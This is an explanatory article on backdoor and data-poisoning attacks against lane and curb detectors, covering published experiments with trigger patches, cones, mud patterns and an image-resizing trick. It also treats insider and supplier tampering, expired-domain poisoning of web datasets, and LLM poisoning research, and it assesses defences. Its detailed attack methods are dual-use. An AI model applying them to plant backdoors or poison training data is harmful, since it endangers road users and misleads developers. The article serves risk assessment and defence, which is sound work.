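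Zhang and colleagues tested a patch of this kind on lane detection by adding a white square to the corner of 10 percent of the TuSimple highway images and moving the lane labels in those images 60 pixels sideways. For the camera in the first section, that is nearly 2 metres at a distance of 20 metres. They then trained LaneATT, a common lane detector, on the altered set. On ordinary test images it placed 94.97 percent of lane points correctly, compared with 95.78 percent when trained on unaltered images. When the test images had the white square, 93.88 percent of the points matched the attacker's false positions.

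A developer who trained this detector would see a score of 94.97 percent and have no unpoisoned version to compare it with. Even if 5 of TuSimple's 2,782 test images contained the trigger and the model got all 5 completely wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the developer would probably not notice. As Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, only the attacker knows what activates the fault.

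### Two cones and 20 altered images

A white square in the corner of an image is easy to add with software but hard to produce on a road. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues instead used two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement near a lane boundary. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers found this arrangement in none of the common driving datasets they inspected.

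They assumed that the attacker works for a company that supplies or labels the data. This person can alter a small share of the training images but has no control over the training and does not know what type of lane detector the developer will use. If S₀ is the original training set, S the images the attacker picks and Sᵗ the altered versions of those images, the poisoned training set is

(S₀ \ S) ∪ Sᵗ

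The attacker replaces the chosen images with altered versions. If the attacker alters 20 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images, the developer still receives 3,626 images, 3,606 of them untouched. The altered images show the cones, and in their labels one boundary of the car's lane runs in the wrong direction.

Han and colleagues trained four detectors on sets with 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 altered images. They tested each on 50 ordinary images and on the same 50 with the cones added. For every image, they measured the angle between the lane's true direction and the direction the detector reported.

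| Detector and method | Ordinary images, 20 poisoned | Images with cones, none poisoned | Images with cones, 20 poisoned | Images with cones, 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN, segmentation | 0.8° | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT, preset candidate lines | 0.6° | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast, row by row | 0.5° | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet, curve coefficients | 2.7° | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

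The cones barely affected the detectors trained on unaltered images, so the large errors come from the poisoning rather than the cones getting in the way. Poisoning twenty images, or 0.55 percent of the training set, produced most of the effect. Poisoning five times as many added 0.8 to 5 degrees. On ordinary images, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as unpoisoned ones.

Lane labels are positions in the picture, so these angles are measured in the picture and are not steering angles. In an image from the camera in the first section, a point on the road 20 metres ahead is 315 pixels above the bottom edge. An error of 20 degrees, measured from the middle of that edge, moves the point about 115 pixels sideways, which is about 3.6 metres on the road, or roughly the width of a lane.

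The paper is less clear about how often the attack works. Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96 percent in the introduction, but report in the appendix that the conventional success rate was very low. They explain that the conventional measure counts every lane line in the picture, while their attack affects only the lane the car is in. One poisoned SCNN model, for example, still scored 70.5 percent for accuracy on images with cones, compared with 94.4 percent on ordinary ones. The explanation is reasonable, but an average angle over 50 images cannot show whether the model erred on nearly all of them or made very large errors on a smaller number.

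The researchers also tried the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo self-driving test car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. Such runs show that real cones can activate a backdoor learned from edited pictures, but the paper does not report how many attempts succeeded.

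### A correct label on a misleading picture

Anyone who checked the 20 altered images would see that the labels did not follow the lane lines, so Han and colleagues developed a second version in which the labels look correct.

The attack exploits the way training software resizes images. Detectors usually work on smaller pictures than the camera takes, so the software shrinks each image first. PolyLaneNet, for example, shrinks TuSimple's images from 1280 by 720 pixels to 320 by 180, which leaves one pixel for every 16. Common resizing functions calculate each new pixel mainly from a few of the old ones. By changing only those few, an attacker can make a large picture that looks normal but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

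People label and check the large picture, which shows a road bending to the right without any cones, so the label describes a right-hand bend. When the picture is shrunk for training, it shows a road bending to the left, with the cones beside it. The label still describes a right-hand bend, so the detector learns to reverse the direction when the cones are there.

For each direction of the attack, Han and colleagues used 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images. The average error on images with cones then ranged from 21.3 to 34.9 degrees, depending on the detector and the direction. The average error on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.2 degrees.

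The attacker has to know which resizing function the developer uses, but only a few are in common use, and an attacker could prepare images for each of them. Nearly all of the 21 open-source TuSimple detectors examined used one of two types of resizing function. The trick fails if the developer crops or rotates the images in a way the attacker did not expect before shrinking them, and anyone who looks at the shrunken images can see the tampering.

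### Mud in place of cones

A camera in a moving car records cones from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to cones in one position often failed when these conditions changed. In their tests, a LaneATT detector poisoned with cones scored 94.18 percent on a measure of attack success when the cones were in the same position as in training. The score fell to 55.30 percent when the cones were moved and to 51.36 percent in simulated bright sunlight.

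Their own attack, BadLANE, uses irregular brown patches that look like mud. The patches vary in shape and position from one training image to the next, and some imitate the effects of sunlight, shadow, rain or snow. The detector therefore learns to respond to a range of muddy patches, including dirt on the camera lens. With 10 percent of TuSimple poisoned, BadLANE averaged 83 to 95 percent on four detectors across the unchanged and changed conditions combined, while the cones averaged 67 to 72 percent.

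Those percentages make weak attacks look stronger than they are. Zhang and colleagues counted the share of lane points that fell within 20 pixels of the false label, and attacks that had evidently failed still scored about 53 percent. The white square, for example, never worked on PolyLaneNet but scored between 52.6 and 52.9 percent in every condition, so a score of 55 percent means almost no effect. With 1 percent of the images poisoned, or about 36, BadLANE scored 74 percent on LaneATT, about halfway between 53 percent and the detector's normal accuracy of 95 percent.

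The methods are easier to tell apart in a different test, where the false labels contained no lane lines. BadLANE scored between 91 and 97 percent, and the cones between 34 and 47. When the false labels straightened the lanes, every method scored at least 86 percent, even the white square. But most highway lanes are nearly straight, so a model could score well on that test without a backdoor.

The researchers also drove a small robot at 1 km/h along a straight section of an indoor model road, with different camera angles and lighting. They counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane.

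| Condition | Runs in which the robot left its lane |
|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 4 of 60 |
| Mud-pattern stickers on the road | 55 of 60 |
| Dirt on the lens | 49 of 60 |

All these runs used a poisoned detector. The paper's main text reports no runs with mud and an unpoisoned detector, so it is unclear how many of the failures the backdoor caused. Detectors without a backdoor can also fail on dirty roads. The tabletop vehicle in the first section had no backdoor, yet it failed most of its runs on roads with shadows or damaged-looking surfaces.

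Using mud as the trigger also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because real mud could set off the backdoor at any time. Test drivers might notice that the car loses its lane on dirty roads, although they would probably take this for an ordinary weakness. A test set of clean highways would not reveal the backdoor.

### Triggers that blend into the street

Liao and colleagues tried to make the altered images harder for people to spot. Their attack, DBALD, uses an image generator to add mud or a cone that matches the road and light in the picture. It places this trigger where a lane detector of the same design as the victim's reacts most strongly to changes. Choosing the position this way instead of at random raised the attack's score on LaneATT from 68.5 to 74.2 percent.

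They tested it on TuSimple and on CULane, a larger set with many busy city streets. The table gives the CULane scores for the attack that moves the lanes sideways, with 10 percent of the images poisoned.

| Detector | Cones | BadLANE | DBALD | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 63.7% | 54.2% | 74.2% | 75.0%, 74.2% |
| ADNet | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.2% | 85.5%, 82.4% |
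| SCNN | 64.2% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 69.8%, 68.8% |
| RESA | 69.2% | 68.2% | 76.9% | 79.0%, 77.4% |

Here cones did better than BadLANE on all four detectors, by more than 9 points on LaneATT and by about one point on the others. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite, possibly because they moved the cones and changed the light in their comparison, and cones fail under those conditions. Attacks also worked less well on city streets than on highways. Averaged over different types of false label, BadLANE's score on LaneATT was 89.5 percent on TuSimple and 54.6 percent on CULane.

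DBALD outperformed the older attacks by a large margin on LaneATT but by only about one point on ADNet. ADNet also lost about 3 points of accuracy on ordinary images, which a developer might notice if earlier versions of the model had done better.

To test the attack with real objects, the researchers photographed cones on four closed roads by day and night. The attack scored 57 percent on 100 of these pictures and 62 percent on 50 pictures with mud. If the researchers used their usual measure, 57 percent is the share of lane points near the false positions, not the share of pictures in which the attack worked. In another of their tests, a trigger too small to work well still scored 32 percent, so the effect of real cones was probably modest. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered the cone score to between 45 and 49 percent. The test used still pictures, so it does not show what a car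 would have done.

### From lane lines to sidewalks

Two papers from 2026 deal with related tasks. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in segmentation models. One of their attacks made models label sidewalk as road when small shapes appeared in the image. It succeeded 91 to 93 percent of the time on three models trained on BDD100K. The experiments had no curb class, so only the border between sidewalk and road showed where the street ended, and the attack removed that border.

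The attack had two weaknesses. On ordinary images, the average IoU of one model, PSPNet, fell from 58.9 to 49.1 percent, a drop any routine test would show, though the best of the three models fell only from 63.2 to 62.8. A single small trigger worked 49 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for five spread over the image, so on a real street the attacker would have to put up several marks and keep them all in view.

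In *Mirage*, Parsons (2026) attacked detectors that find objects in laser scans. The attack added correctly labelled examples to the training data and did not require access to the model. With 0.5 percent of the training data poisoned, the PointPillars detector assigned 73 percent of the marked objects to the attacker's chosen class. A laser scanner can serve as a check on a camera that someone has misled with marks on the road, but this result suggests that the scanner's detector could also have a backdoor if its training data came from an untrustworthy source.

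### What the attacker has to know

The attacks differ in how much they require of the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access to training data | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, false labels | images and labels | a small part | none |
| Han and colleagues, correct-looking labels | images only | a small part | the resizing function, or a list of likely ones |
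| BadLANE | images and labels | the whole set | the type of detector |
| DBALD | images and labels | the whole set | the detector's design |
| *Poisoning the Pixels* | images and labels | a part, plus similar images | only the general task |
| *Mirage* | laser scans only | a small number of added examples | none |

The newer lane attacks assume a better-informed attacker than the 2022 one did. An employee of the carmaker might know the detector's design and have the full training set, but a labelling contractor who handles one batch of images probably would not.

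In a test by Liao and colleagues, an attacker who guessed the wrong detector design would have lost only about 5 points. Triggers placed using LaneATT scored 71.5 percent when used to poison RESA, compared with 76.9 percent for triggers placed for RESA itself and 69.4 percent for triggers in random positions.

An attacker who plants a backdoor also does not have to guess how the finished model works, because the altered images help to shape it. That guesswork limits test-time attacks. Stickers designed on public models mostly failed to hide signs from production cars, whose models are secret and work differently. But a backdoor works only if the altered images reach the developer and stay in the training set, and if someone later places the trigger in view of the car's cameras.

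None of the three lane-detection papers tested a production car or a carmaker's own training process. Production software may filter out a false lane that appears in only one image, but the false lane would be harder to reject if the trigger stayed in view, as with the dirty road patches described earlier.

### Twenty images or half a percent

Carmakers train on far more images than the 3,626 in TuSimple. An attacker who had to poison 20 of those, or 0.55 percent, would have to poison about 5,500 in a set of a million if what matters is the share of poisoned images. If what matters is their number, 20 would still be enough, or 0.002 percent of the larger set.

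Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same throughout. If a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, the largest training set would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used to adapt an existing model.

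The lane-detection experiments cannot show whether an attack on a camera system depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. Han and colleagues always used the same 3,626 images, so whenever they increased the number of poisoned ones, the share rose too. The other two teams also varied the share within a fixed dataset. Comparing TuSimple with CULane cannot separate the two either, because the datasets differ in their streets as well as in their number of images. The DBALD paper is also unclear about its numbers, since it equates 1 percent of the data with 177 images, although CULane has about 88,000 for training. A proper test would keep the same 20 poisoned images and add more and more ordinary ones from similar roads.

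There is a reason to expect that the number matters when the trigger is rare. Suppose k poisoned images show the trigger with a false label, and m ordinary images happen to show it with a correct one. The share of false labels among all the images with the trigger is then

k / (k + m)

Han and colleagues found no ordinary images with their arrangement of cones, so m was zero and every image containing the trigger trained the detector to give the false answer. Adding a million ordinary street images without that arrangement would leave the fraction of such trigger images at 100 percent.

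When the trigger also occurs naturally in ordinary images, the poisoned share of the dataset matters. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in 129 ordinary images. If any cone could serve as the trigger, 20 poisoned images would make up only 13 percent of the examples containing one (20/149), and the model would mostly learn the correct lanes. A dataset ten times as large would have about ten times as many ordinary images with cones, so the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned images to reach the same fraction.

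This reasoning leaves out how often training uses each image. If a developer adds data without training for longer, each image is used fewer times, and 20 examples may not be enough for the model to learn the trigger. Triggers on a road also vary more than triggers in text, because a patch of mud looks different from every distance and in every light, while a phrase can be repeated exactly. A camera model therefore probably needs more examples to learn its trigger.

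## Who could tamper with the training data

The experiments in the previous section began with the altered images already in the training set, but on a real project someone has to put them there. Many of the people who handle a street image can change either the picture or its label but not both, so they could not carry out most of the attacks described so far.

### One picture's route to the model

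A camera in a test car or a customer's car might take the picture of the residential street. The car sends it to the company's storage, where an employee or a program selects it for training. Annotators at a labelling firm outline the curb, and the firm returns the labelled image to storage. The developer may add pictures from a public dataset or a volunteer project, and often starts from a pretrained model that another organisation supplied.

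| Person with access | Can change the image | Can change the label | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a recording car | by staging a scene | no | the company may never select the recording |
| Volunteer who uploads photographs | yes | no | the developer may never select them |
| Annotator | rarely | yes | a colleague checks the work |
| Host of a public dataset | yes | yes | earlier users still have the original files |
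| Intruder in the company's storage | yes | yes | needs a login that permits changes |
| Employee who prepares training data | yes | yes | colleagues may notice |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | no, but can alter the model | no | the developer's own training may weaken the fault |

A driver could put two cones beside the driveway and film them, but an honest annotator would still label the scene correctly, so the model would learn the right answer. The resizing trick fools an honest annotator, but it requires editing the image file. End-to-end driving models are more exposed to a dishonest driver because they are trained to copy the path the human drove. A driver who swerves whenever the cones appear supplies both the picture and the wrong answer.

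Mapillary chose the 25,000 images in its Vistas dataset from about 140 million photographs, or one in 5,600, so a volunteer who uploaded an altered photograph had little chance of getting it into the dataset. If the choice had been random, an attacker would have had to upload about 112,000 altered photographs to get 20 into the dataset. An attacker who could guess the selection criteria would have needed fewer. Mapillary sometimes picked the images on which an existing model did worst, so photographs of strange-looking streets were more likely to be chosen.

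Employees face the fewest obstacles to tampering with the data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that insiders can add a small number of poisoned examples directly to a training set. Someone on the perception team could also check whether those examples survived data selection and whether the finished model responds to the trigger.

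### Many developers, one source

A carmaker can vet its own staff, but it has little control over the people who build the public resources it uses. Lohn (2021) argues in *Poison in the Well* that machine learning has a common point of failure in shared datasets, pretrained models and code libraries. Developers reuse them to save time and rarely check them, so one malicious change can reach every product built on the same source.

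His evidence that attackers would exploit this comes from ordinary software. The volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a code library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of the work and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer soon added code that stole login details, but only when the library was part of one particular Bitcoin wallet. A backdoor in a lane detector would similarly be harmless until its trigger appeared.

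A poisoned image has a less predictable effect than a malicious line of code, which usually runs the same way in every program that includes it. The image's effect depends on how each developer selects and crops images and trains the model, and some of the resulting models may not learn the fault at all.

Pretrained models could carry a fault further, because the supplier has already done the training. Lohn considers them even harder to check than datasets, since a supplier may withhold the training data or provide a clean set that it did not use. He describes an attack on language models in which the backdoor could survive retraining on new data. Such an attack would be harder against a lane detector, because a general image model does not yet report lanes. Its supplier would have to disturb the features that a later lane detector relies on, without knowing which detector that will be.

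Public access also lets outsiders find mistakes, but they can take a long time to do so. According to Sophos, thousands of students had used the Udacity driving images that turned out to lack labels for pedestrians and cyclists. Anyone who opened the pictures could see those errors, and subtle tampering would be much harder to spot. The licence also allowed Roboflow, an outside company, to change the labels and publish a corrected version. Its changes were harmless, but they illustrate another risk, because anyone who switched to the new version had to trust them.

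Lohn suggested that governments discuss declaring driving datasets and models off-limits to attack, because weakening them would mainly endanger civilians. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how serious the security risks were.

### Forty thousand images for $60

Some public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was published. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could change these pictures after the publisher had collected them.

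A website's owner rents its domain name and loses it if the payments stop. Anyone can then buy the name and serve different pictures at the old addresses. The dataset's list of addresses and captions stays the same, so the attacker looks for expired addresses whose captions already suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten such datasets had expired and how much those domains would cost to buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of captioned web images. That is about 40,800 pictures in LAION-400M. Older lists were more exposed, but even COYO-700M had expired domains on the day of its release, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

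The researchers then bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing pictures. At least ten users a month were still downloading LAION-400M. The researchers sent these users an error message instead of the pictures, so they did not poison any data.

To test what an attacker could achieve, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen picture into the attacker's category in 60 percent of attempts. In another version of the attack, a filter based on such a model classed a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90 percent of the time. These tests show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions, but they involved general image models and did not directly measure the effect on lane-line recognition.

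The same team also studied Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though volunteers soon reverse most bad edits. Many training sets use copies of it made on a published schedule. By editing each article shortly before it is copied, an attacker could get false text into an estimated 6.5 percent of articles in the English copy, although limits on rapid editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale. A volunteer-edited road map could have the same weakness if developers copied it at predictable times. Wikipedia's editors reversed half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day before finalising a copy would help.

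After the researchers warned them, the publishers of six of the datasets began to supply each picture with a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals any change to the file. The researchers also gave the most widely used download program an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The check also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, another of these lists, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Website owners had resized, compressed or otherwise altered the other online pictures, mostly for ordinary reasons. A developer who insisted on exact matches would lose two-thirds of the dataset. The codes also don't protect against a publisher who included a poisoned picture in the original list.

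### Driving videos that users download themselves

At least one large driving dataset works in a similar way. *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenDV-YouTube, a collection of 2,139 videos from 43 YouTube uploaders, more than 1,700 hours in all. In March 2024 OpenDriveLab, the group behind it, released the video list, along with programs for downloading the videos. On its dataset page, OpenDriveLab offers descriptions and driving commands for the footage but tells users to obtain the videos themselves.

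The video addresses all belong to YouTube, so buying expired domains would not work. Someone who took over an uploader's account would still need a way to change a video without changing its address. The uploaders are a more direct risk. Each supplied about 40 hours on average, or 2.3 percent of the footage. That is a larger share than any of the 2022 cone-based attacks on lane detection needed. However, an uploader would have had to poison the videos before the researchers chose them, without knowing they would be chosen.

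Driving footage from YouTube has no hand-drawn curb or lane labels. Developers use it to train models to predict what a camera will record next, then adapt these models to driving. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a model trained first on OpenDV-YouTube and then on nuPlan and nuScenes, whose recordings include the paths the cars took. A fault planted in the YouTube videos would affect the final model only if it persisted through that later training.

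The makers of nuScenes, nuPlan and Cityscapes recorded their own images and supply them as files, so an attacker cannot alter these datasets by taking over an expired web address. The attacker would have to change the files on the publisher's server, offer an altered copy elsewhere or replace the files during download. Replacing files during download was possible with ImageNet, which many developers use for pretraining. Lohn reported in 2021 that the ImageNet website had until recently sent files without encryption.

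Tampering with datasets distributed as lists of web links mainly affects pretrained models. The labels for curbs and lane lines usually come in archives or from the carmaker's own projects, so tampering by annotators is a greater concern for them than tampering by the owners of old websites.

### Annotators and the colleagues who check them

Researchers and companies often pay outsiders to draw labels. Pallas Ludens helped with the coarse Cityscapes labels, and Autti labelled the Udacity driving images that Roboflow later checked. A project can have a colleague check each image, as Mapillary did. For simpler questions, it can ask several people and take the majority answer, as Northcutt and colleagues did. Paying five people to each outline a whole street would cost five times as much as paying one, so it is cheaper to have a second person check the first person's work.

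Dishonest workers could exploit the limits of such checks. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses seemed suspicious or unreliable. Carelessness may explain many of these, but he infers that 3 to 5 percent of annotators, working together, could systematically change a model's behaviour.

Whether they could depends heavily on the check. Suppose 5 percent of annotators falsify every label they draw, and a randomly chosen colleague reviews each image. In a set of 3,626 images, the size of TuSimple's training set, the dishonest annotators would falsify about 181 labels. If honest reviewers caught every false label, only those reviewed by another dishonest worker would remain:

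3,626 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 9

If honest reviewers missed one false label in ten, the number would rise to about 26:

3,626 × 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 26

That is more than the 20 images Han and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in TuSimple, but they also edited cones into the pictures. An annotator who can change only labels has to use an object already in the images as the trigger. If honest colleagues correctly label other images showing the same kind of object, the model will mostly learn the correct answer. A small group could plant a backdoor this way only if it handled most of the images showing some rare object.

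The dishonest workers in this calculation receive their images at random. Hershkovitz warns that on some platforms workers can choose which items to label, so a group could concentrate on unusual driveways, for example. Assigning images and reviewers at random would make this harder.

### Break-ins and open documents

Recent security failures at data suppliers have left training material open to outsiders. In June 2025, TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* described a Business Insider investigation of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI had kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages, including instructions and training data. Some of the files were editable.

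Editable labelling instructions would be an efficient target. An annotator can mislabel only the images in their own queue, but one altered sentence in the manual could make every honest annotator mark curb cuts as curb, and reviewers following the same manual would approve the result. TechRepublic does not mention any such change, and the Google, Meta and xAI projects it names were AI projects that did not involve street images.

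In spring 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the attack started with malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lohn had warned of a similar route, in which a shared library gives attackers access to many organisations at once. The hackers may have reached datasets used by Mercor's clients, but the company has not confirmed this, and the reports describe theft and extortion rather than altered labels.

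In October 2026, attackers used the credentials of Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs and trains AI models, to enter part of Uber's cloud storage. Uber's lawyers said the valid login set off no alerts, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The attackers took names, addresses and images of driver's licences, in a breach that affected at least 16,236 drivers. Fireworks AI said the attackers had also accessed incomplete model weights and datasets belonging to a limited number of its customers.

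None of these incidents involved curb or lane labels, but they make unauthorised access to such labels more believable. Access that lets someone copy a file does not always let them change it. The Uber login worked only in the area set up for that supplier, so keeping a supplier's storage separate from the main training set can limit the damage. A company that labels street images needs to send its contractor copies of the pictures but does not need to let the contractor change the originals.

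### Why an attacker might not bother

Sceptics can point out that researchers at Waymo and NVIDIA trained their models on large collections of recorded driving and did not have to rely on a list of old web addresses. To tamper with those recordings, an outsider would need a stolen login or a willing accomplice, and either carries a risk of discovery that buying a $10 domain name does not.

Even after an attacker gets altered images into the dataset, the developer may discard them as repetitive, crop them in an unexpected way or train a new model on later recordings. An outsider usually cannot see whether this has happened or test the finished model. Months later, someone must also put the trigger in front of a car that runs the right software.

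It is also unclear what an attacker would gain. The group behind the LiteLLM attack collected credentials, and the intruders at Fireworks AI wanted to make money from access to computing power. A hidden fault in a lane detector would be harder to sell than either. An attacker could conceivably use it to extort the developer, but would have to prove that the fault exists, which would help the developer find it.

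Someone who wants to make one car crash can tamper with the road rather than the training data. This is not easy on a clearly marked road, because a painted white line rarely misled openpilot, and the dirt patterns that did required full knowledge of its software. But an attacker does not need to deceive a lane detector, since an obstacle in the road can endanger any car.

This is a strong reason not to expect ordinary criminals to poison lane data, but it applies less to a hostile state or an embittered employee. A state could value a fault that reaches every car using the same model and stays hidden until a crisis, even if it earns no money. Lohn notes that Russian and Chinese hackers have repeatedly tampered with software before its delivery or through updates. An employee already has access and can watch the training, which removes most of the practical obstacles. The most likely attackers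 are therefore people inside the company or its suppliers, or intruders using their logins.

### What the lack of a known case means

Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Hershkovitz reports a confirmed poisoning of a driving dataset. Hershkovitz concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but his four main cases support this unevenly. Users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated material where language models may learn from it. Both cases involved text from sources open to almost anyone. The third case includes LAION, which Carlini and colleagues showed they could poison but left untouched, and the fourth was a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

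Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used their method by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, among domains with more than ten images, they found one such domain, owned by a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had used this attack on either dataset by the time of the search. The search would not have revealed an attack by a publisher or an annotator, or one on a carmaker's private data.

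How much an absence of known cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely investigators are to notice one. Suppose 5 percent of driving datasets contained poisoned images and investigators would detect one case in ten. A dataset in which they had found nothing would still have about a 4.5 percent chance of being poisoned:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.045

If they would detect nine cases in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

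Outsiders probably have little chance of detecting tampering in carmakers' private datasets. The public cannot inspect the images, a backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and if one car failed to detect a lane, investigators could easily blame dirt or faded paint. A fault that made many cars crash in the same way would be much harder to miss, so the lack of a known case is stronger evidence that no one has triggered a large attack than that no small or dormant one exists.

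## Finding poisoned images and limiting their effect

A developer who suspects tampering can inspect the training images or test the finished model for a hidden fault, but both approaches miss some kinds of poisoning. A training method based on voting guarantees correct results despite a small number of poisoned images, but it lowers accuracy, and nobody seems to have applied it to lanes or curbs.

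### How many images to check

If a share p of the images is poisoned and a reviewer checks n images picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about

1 − (1 − p)^n

Han and colleagues planted a backdoor with 20 altered images among 3,626, or 0.55 percent. A reviewer who checks about 540 images has a 95 percent chance of coming across one of them. If 20 images in a million were poisoned, the reviewer would have to check about 150,000 for the same chance. At 30 seconds per image, that is 1,250 hours of work instead of four and a half. (The formula allows the reviewer to draw the same image twice. Without repeats, the numbers fall to about 500 and 139,000, or 14 percent of the set in both cases.)

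Checking each supplier's batch separately does not reduce the total number of images to check. If all 20 poisoned images were in one batch of 5,000, about 750 checks would probably find at least one of them. But a million images make up 200 such batches, and the developer would have to check 750 images in each unless it had reason to suspect one supplier.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned image they check. A reviewer who misses half of the poisoned images has to check twice as many images to get the same result. Images altered with the resizing trick look normal at full size, so checking more images at that size does not help to find them.

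Nobody has shown that 20 poisoned images in a million are enough to plant a backdoor in a lane detector, though a similar proportion has worked on an image classifier. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, added a black square covering a sixteenth of the picture to 32 of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and changed their labels. The trained model then put 70 percent of new photographs with the square into the attacker's category. When the trigger was a single black pixel, 32 poisoned photographs had no effect, and it took about 1,300 to reach 67 percent.

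### Filtering by internal features

Software can examine every image, which avoids the limits of sampling. In one common method, the developer first trains a model on the suspect data. Between the image and the final answer, the model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called its internal features. The software groups training images with similar labels and gives each image a score:

score = distance between the image's features and the group's average features

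The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. If a picture shows a straight road with two cones but its label bends left, it should stand out among pictures of real left-hand bends. Han and colleagues did not test such a filter on their attack.

The filter also removes good but unusual images. Removing the top 1 percent of a million images would discard 10,000, of which at most 20 would be poisoned in the example above. The rest would probably include many of the rare driveways that the developer collected so many images to find. People could review the 10,000 images instead, which would take about 83 hours.

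An attacker may also be able to design poisoned images whose features look ordinary. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that defences based on rules of thumb, including such filters, have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* an arms race in which most defences work only against known attacks.

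### Pruning a poisoned lane detector

Some defences look for the backdoor in the finished model. Fine-Pruning removes units that are hardly active on ordinary images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. The developer then trains the pruned model a little longer to restore its accuracy.

Han and colleagues tried this on the SCNN detector, removing up to 400 of the 1,024 units in one layer. The table shows the accuracy of the model they had poisoned with false labels.

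| Units removed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images with cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 150 | 94.0% | 70.7% |
| 250 | 92.5% | 69.5% |
| 300 | 88.2% | 67.1% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

Pruning did not remove the backdoor. Removing it would have raised accuracy on images with cones towards 94 percent, but that accuracy hardly changed at first and then fell, along with accuracy on ordinary images. The same thing happened with a model poisoned through the resizing trick, whose accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 87.9 to 59.2 percent.

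The units that respond to cones may also help to find lanes, in which case pruning cannot remove the response to cones without damaging lane detection. But the test covered only one detector and one layer, and the paper gives no details of the retraining, so a better version of the method might work.

Han and colleagues ruled out two other well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, without running them, because both were built for models that predict a class, whereas a lane detector returns positions. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model predict that class whatever else the image shows. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. STRIP blends the image being checked with several ordinary ones. The predicted class normally varies between blends, but a trigger can keep it the same.

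This argument is weaker for models that use classes internally. SCNN classifies each pixel by whether it belongs to a lane line, and a curb segmentation model assigns pixels to classes such as curb and sidewalk. A developer could also adapt STRIP to measure how far the predicted lanes move from one blended image to the next.

### Comparing an image with its shrunken copy

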